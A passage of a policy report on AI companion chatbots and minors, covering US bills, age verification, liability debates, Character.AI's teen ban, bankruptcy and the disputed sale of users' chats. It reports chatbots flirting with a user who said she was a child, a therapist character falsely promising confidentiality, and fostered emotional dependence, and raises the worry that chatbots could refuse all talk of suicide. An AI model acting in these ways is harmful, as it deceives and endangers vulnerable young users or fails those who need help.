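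Markey worries that a chatbot could put advertisements in its answers, or steer users towards products without their noticing. This matters more if the user regards the chatbot as a friend. ITIF replies that advertising pays for free services, and that poorer households would lose most from a ban.

CHT's policy page lists four priorities: liability and duties of care, "Don't Humanize AI", personal protections, and whistleblower protection. Keeping minors off AI companions isn't among them, though CHT could still support it.

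Congress is also considering broader packages on children's online safety. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reports that the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved one in August 2026. It includes privacy safeguards for children who use chatbots and "family accounts" for their parents. The House passed its own version in June. The chambers disagree about whether technology companies should have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, a duty similar to the one CHT wants for AI.

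### What the laws would mean in one case

Suppose a 15-year-old in California spends months talking to a companion chatbot that professes to love her, becomes isolated and seriously injures herself.

If the AI LEAD Act were in force, a parent could sue the developer on her behalf, and so could the state's attorney general. To win a negligent design claim, they would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured her. They would also have to describe a reasonable alternative, perhaps a version for teenagers that doesn't play romantic partners, unless the original design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill ties this requirement to negligence claims and doesn't make clear whether it also applies to strict liability. The four-year limit for suing wouldn't start to run until she turned 18. The law wouldn't prescribe any changes to the app, but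 a court could award damages and order the company to change the design.

SB 243 is already law, and anyone injured by a violation can sue. If a child sued, her lawyers would have to show that the company broke a specific rule and that this injured her. The company might have had no procedure for users who talk about self-harm, for example, or might have known she was a minor and never reminded her to take a break. Her lawyers wouldn't need to design a better chatbot. But if the company followed every rule, she would have no claim under SB 243, however attached she became, though she could still try an ordinary product liability suit. The law requires the company to provide the notices and referrals and report each year on how often it made them, but not to make the chatbot less affectionate.

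Under the GUARD Act, a company would commit an offence by letting a minor use an AI companion. It would have to check its users' ages and turn minors away. Government lawyers would enforce the law, and they wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot had injured the child.

These laws could also reinforce one another. The AI LEAD Act would treat a product that violated an applicable safety law as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. If courts accepted SB 243 or the GUARD Act as such a law, a plaintiff who showed a violation would not have to prove separately that the product was defective, but would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

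### Age checks, bans and free expression

ITIF's main objection to bans is that a company can't exclude minors without checking everyone's age. ID checks are fairly accurate but force adults to reveal who they are, and some adults have no government ID. Software that estimates age from a face is less intrusive. ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate for one service, Yoti, with 13- to 17-year-olds. That figure means little unless we also know how many adults the software mistakes for teenagers, since software could catch every teenager by flagging everyone who looks under 40.

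ITIF would rather have Congress require a "child flag", a device-wide setting that parents could switch on once and that websites and apps serving age-restricted content would have to respect. This would protect adults' privacy much better, but it wouldn't help children whose parents never switch it on. Parents who haven't heard of companion chatbots have less reason to do so. ITIF also says, correctly, that children often get round bans, but they could also get round a device setting by borrowing someone else's phone.

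Public Knowledge, a technology policy nonprofit, is more concerned about young people's freedom of expression. It argues that the GUARD Act defines chatbots so broadly that it would keep minors from using almost all of them, including for learning and creative work. This may overstate the bill's reach, since Hawley's office and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* both describe the ban as covering AI companions. However, The Record adds that civil liberties groups also find the language too broad. If courts read the bill to include general assistants such as ChatGPT, the ban would affect far more teenagers.

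Public Knowledge also points out that a ban lets companies sell an unsafe product as long as they sell it only to adults. It would prefer a separate version for under-18s, with the harmful features changed or removed. CHT would probably agree with this argument, since its own complaint is about how companies design chatbots. Public Knowledge accepts age limits for sexual chatbots, though.

### Objections to liability

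Public Knowledge doubts that the AI LEAD Act is needed, because existing product liability law may already cover AI. Conway's ruling partly supports this, but a family in another state would have to argue the question again.

Its stronger objection concerns open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. It fears that a small team could be liable for what strangers did with its work, while OpenAI, worth $500 billion when Public Knowledge was writing, could treat the occasional lawsuit as a nuisance. The bill does protect developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". But a modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and people who publish an open model usually do both. The sponsors could fix this with a clearer exemption. (Public Knowledge also says that developers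 would have to prove there was no safer design. The bill puts the burden of proving a safer alternative on the person suing.)

ITIF objects to duties of care in general. It argues that "harm" is too vague, so companies would face expensive and frivolous lawsuits and would protect themselves by blocking useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. This is a serious worry, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all could fail the teenagers who most need to talk. The AI LEAD Act's requirement of a safer alternative design would block some weak claims. But its definition of harm includes any "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and it's hard to say what that covers.

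The AI LEAD Act also wouldn't give companies a single set of rules, because it would override state laws only where they conflicted with it and would let states adopt stronger protections. In August 2026 ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, and it complains that most legislation doesn't distinguish AI companions from general-purpose chatbots. Companies are trying to shape these bills. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Google's push for loopholes.

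### Can lawsuits prevent harm?

Although a lawsuit comes after someone has been hurt, CHT argues that liability also creates a "forward-looking obligation", because companies that expect to pay for injuries will try to avoid causing them. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024) similarly calls product liability one of the most promising ways to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

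How well liability deters companies depends on how often injured people win. Suppose an app has 10 million young users and seriously injures one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. If ten families win $5 million each, the company loses $50 million, so it would save money by spending anything less than that on a safer design that prevented the injuries. If only one family can prove what caused the injury, the safer design is worth just $5 million to the company. A start-up that expects to run out of money before the cases reach trial has even less reason to pay for one, so liability probably deters Google more than it deters a small companion-app company.

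Rules that apply before anyone is hurt avoid this weakness, but they have to target the right thing. ITIF thinks break reminders and warning labels are close to useless because most people ignore them. Colorado's HB 1263 addresses CHT's concerns about engagement more directly, since it bans giving users points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them chatting.

Some people, including the law professor Gaia Bernstein, favour a public-health approach. Under this approach, a government can act on risks across a whole population without proving what happened to one child. But it needs good evidence about that population, and that evidence is still lacking for minors.

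The People-First Chatbot Act, which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced in July 2026, would require safety assessments for chatbots and bar them from implying that they hold a professional licence in fields such as healthcare. CHT proposed similar testing in 2024, but the AI LEAD Act left it out. The assessments could reveal a dangerous design before a child was injured, if assessors tested months of conversation as well as single chats.

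## How have Character.AI, Google and other companies responded?

Character.AI added safety features after Garcia sued, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters. Google denied responsibility for the app and later helped write state laws on chatbots. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. On December 7 and 8, a judge is due to consider whether an investment fund's new company can buy the app, along with millions of users' chats.

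### Character.AI's ban on teenagers' chats

Character.AI made its first changes in late 2024. It introduced a separate model for under-18s, directed users who mentioned self-harm to a helpline and told people when they had been chatting for an hour, but it still let teenagers talk to a character for as long as they liked.

Character.AI's moderation also missed some obvious cases. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a test in which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had had more than 3,000 conversations. The character kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

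On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chats for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and lower that limit over the following weeks. In Senate testimony that September, Garcia (2025) had cited public reports that users averaged more than two hours a day, so the initial limit would have made little difference to an average user. After the ban, teenagers would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with characters. The company also announced a new age-assurance system to estimate or verify users' ages.

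Character.AI said it was responding partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats. It also said it wanted to set a precedent for the industry, and called its measures "more conservative than our peers". In giving these reasons, the company did not admit that the chats had hurt anyone.

The families' lawyers disagreed about how much credit the company deserved. Matthew Bergman said he had seen a company take responsibility in this way only once in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain called the ban a "good first step", but complained that the company hadn't explained how it would check ages or protect users' privacy. She also worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a chatbot they depended on. Garcia said the age checks were "meaningless" unless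 the company explained how they would work.

Chamber of Progress, the industry group that had supported Google's request to appeal, saw the ban as voluntary self-regulation, like age ratings for films. Its vice president of litigation, Kathleen Farley, said the First Amendment encourages companies to make such choices for themselves. That description is strained, because Character.AI itself linked the decision to pressure from regulators.

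Jain's other objection is closest to CHT's view of AI companions. She said the ban did nothing about the features that make people dependent on chatbots or the incentives to build them, and she expected the next wave of lawsuits to concern adults. She was right that the age limit left the adult product unchanged. But a 14-year-old who can't get past the age check is safer with no chats than with better-designed ones.

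Outsiders can't easily tell how many teenagers the ban kept out. A year later, Character.AI still had more than 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors, but this doesn't show that the ban failed, because teenagers could keep their accounts for the other features. The figure also leaves out users who gave a false date of birth, whom a proper test would need to identify.

Character.AI announced further measures in 2026. According to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026), these included more help for users who express suicidal thoughts, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users.

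### Google, OpenAI and Meta

After Judge Conway let Garcia's case proceed, a spokesperson said that Google had not created, designed or managed the Character.AI app or any component of it. This contradicts Garcia's claim that Google helped make a defective part of the product. The statement doesn't address her other claim, that Google knew the model was dangerous and supplied the computing power anyway. Google settled in January 2026, so neither claim went to trial.

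McQue reported for NPR in September 2026 that Google was also helping to write state laws on chatbot safety, and that technology companies wanted the laws to exempt some of their key products. An exemption can be reasonable, since a homework assistant isn't an AI companion. But far more American teenagers use ChatGPT than Character.AI, so a law that exempted general-purpose assistants would miss most of the chatbot use it was meant to make safer.

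The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Google's parent Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how their chatbots affect children and how they make money from user engagement. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Internal company records would still be much better evidence about engagement optimisation than anything CHT has had.

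OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT that same month, shortly after Adam Raine's family sued. Parents can set hours when their child can't use the chatbot, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. OpenAI also said it would estimate which users were under 18 and give them a more restricted version. Like the "child flag" that ITIF favours, the parental controls protect children only if their parents set them up.

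Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples in the guidelines were inaccurate and that it had removed them. Nolan reports that the company then announced controls that would let parents block AI characters and see summaries of the topics their children discussed with AI.

Character.AI's ban was stricter than either company's parental controls. Character.AI also gave up more, since conversations with characters were its main product, whereas Meta would still have Facebook and Instagram without its AI characters.

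### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer.

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.AI told the court its legal costs had contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

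The company's accounts support this. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises figures that Koebler took from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. It saved money by using cheaper chips and by adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent about $7 million a month on computing and about $2.5 million on pay and benefits.

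The company's total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. Had it earned that much every month in 2026, it would still have lost about $4 million a month before legal fees. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

These numbers complicate CHT's claim that engagement pays. Engagement usually pays on social media, because showing someone another hour of posts costs the platform very little and sells more advertising. But a companion app pays for the computing behind every reply. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, and earned most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription. If the number of users stayed about the same, it took in roughly 27 cents per user in its best month and spent about 35 cents per user on computing in 2026. The company probably lost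 money on devoted users who never subscribed.

A company can pursue engagement for years without profiting from it. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and Google paid more than that for its 2024 deal with the company. Both were presumably paying for the technology and future growth as well as current sales.

The company also introduced advertising in mid-2025. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months. Someone who chats for longer sees more advertisements but pays the same subscription, so Character.AI's incentive to keep people chatting probably grew as it ran short of money.

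Other companies may do better financially than Character.AI. AI companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That is revenue, not profit, but Character.AI roughly halved its computing bill in two years. If replies keep getting cheaper, long conversations could become profitable, and CHT's description of the incentives would then fit the industry better than it fitted Character.AI.

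### The auction

Character.AI sold its assets in two parts. It announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Disney had won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and some of the company's legal claims, for $20 million. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters without permission.

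Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, including its brand and AI models, with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The rest was non-cash consideration, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. If the deal falls through, Immersive Holdings can buy the app instead.

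Little is known about the winner. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) found that it was formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI picked its $10 million offer as the opening bid. Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the judge would approve the opening bid only if the company disclosed the backer's name. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and a court-ordered privacy ombudsman then dropped their objections to the company's role as opening bidder.

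The terms of the sale also matter to anyone the app may have injured. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allowed. Smirks and Pangs agreed to take on certain liabilities, but a family that hasn't yet sued may find that the new owner isn't liable and Character.AI has no money left to pay. Product liability would do little for that family, even if chatbots were clearly products under the law.

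### The fight over users' chats

State attorneys general intervened two days after the bankruptcy filing. They told the court that any sale had to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By early November, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions. None of them appeared in the company's 48-page draft contract, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

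The coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general when it objected to Smirks and Pangs' opening bid on November 20. It said the sale would include chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The buyer would also get IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. People had told the characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

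The attorneys general argued that state law barred the sale of this information and that Character.AI had promised users it wouldn't sell it. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could use the chats however it liked and wouldn't have to honour requests to delete them. At a minimum, the coalition wanted the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from the sale.

Some users had reason to expect confidentiality. A Character.AI character posing as a therapist promised testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes this example from the states' first filing. The promise had no basis and shows how a humanlike character can mislead people about privacy as well as about its feelings.

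On December 2, Character.AI replied that it wasn't selling to a "data buyer". It said user information would go to the new owner so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said it would not transfer accounts belonging to under-18s or data associated with them.

That concession addresses much of the objection about children. It doesn't seem to have deterred the buyer, since Smirks and Pangs' final cash bid was more than twice its opening offer. But it leaves some gaps, because the states wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, while the company's statement covers the accounts of users who are under 18. Someone who confided in a character at 15 and has since turned 18 may not benefit, and a child who registered as an adult wouldn't either.

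Removing the chats wouldn't necessarily remove what the models had learned from them. Character.AI says in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions, and Kentucky's attorney general alleges that it used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. Jones points out that a model can retain personal information from its training data, and that nobody has established whether Sewell Setzer's chats were used to train Character.AI's models.

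The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cited cases where the FTC made companies destroy such models, including a 2022 order over data that a weight-loss app had collected from children under 13. A similar order would make Character.AI's app worth much less, at least at first. But because the company now adapts openly available models, a buyer could probably retrain the originals without the disputed chats.

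Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider both deals at the hearing, and Character.AI expects to complete them around December 31. CHT doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the bankruptcy or the sale.
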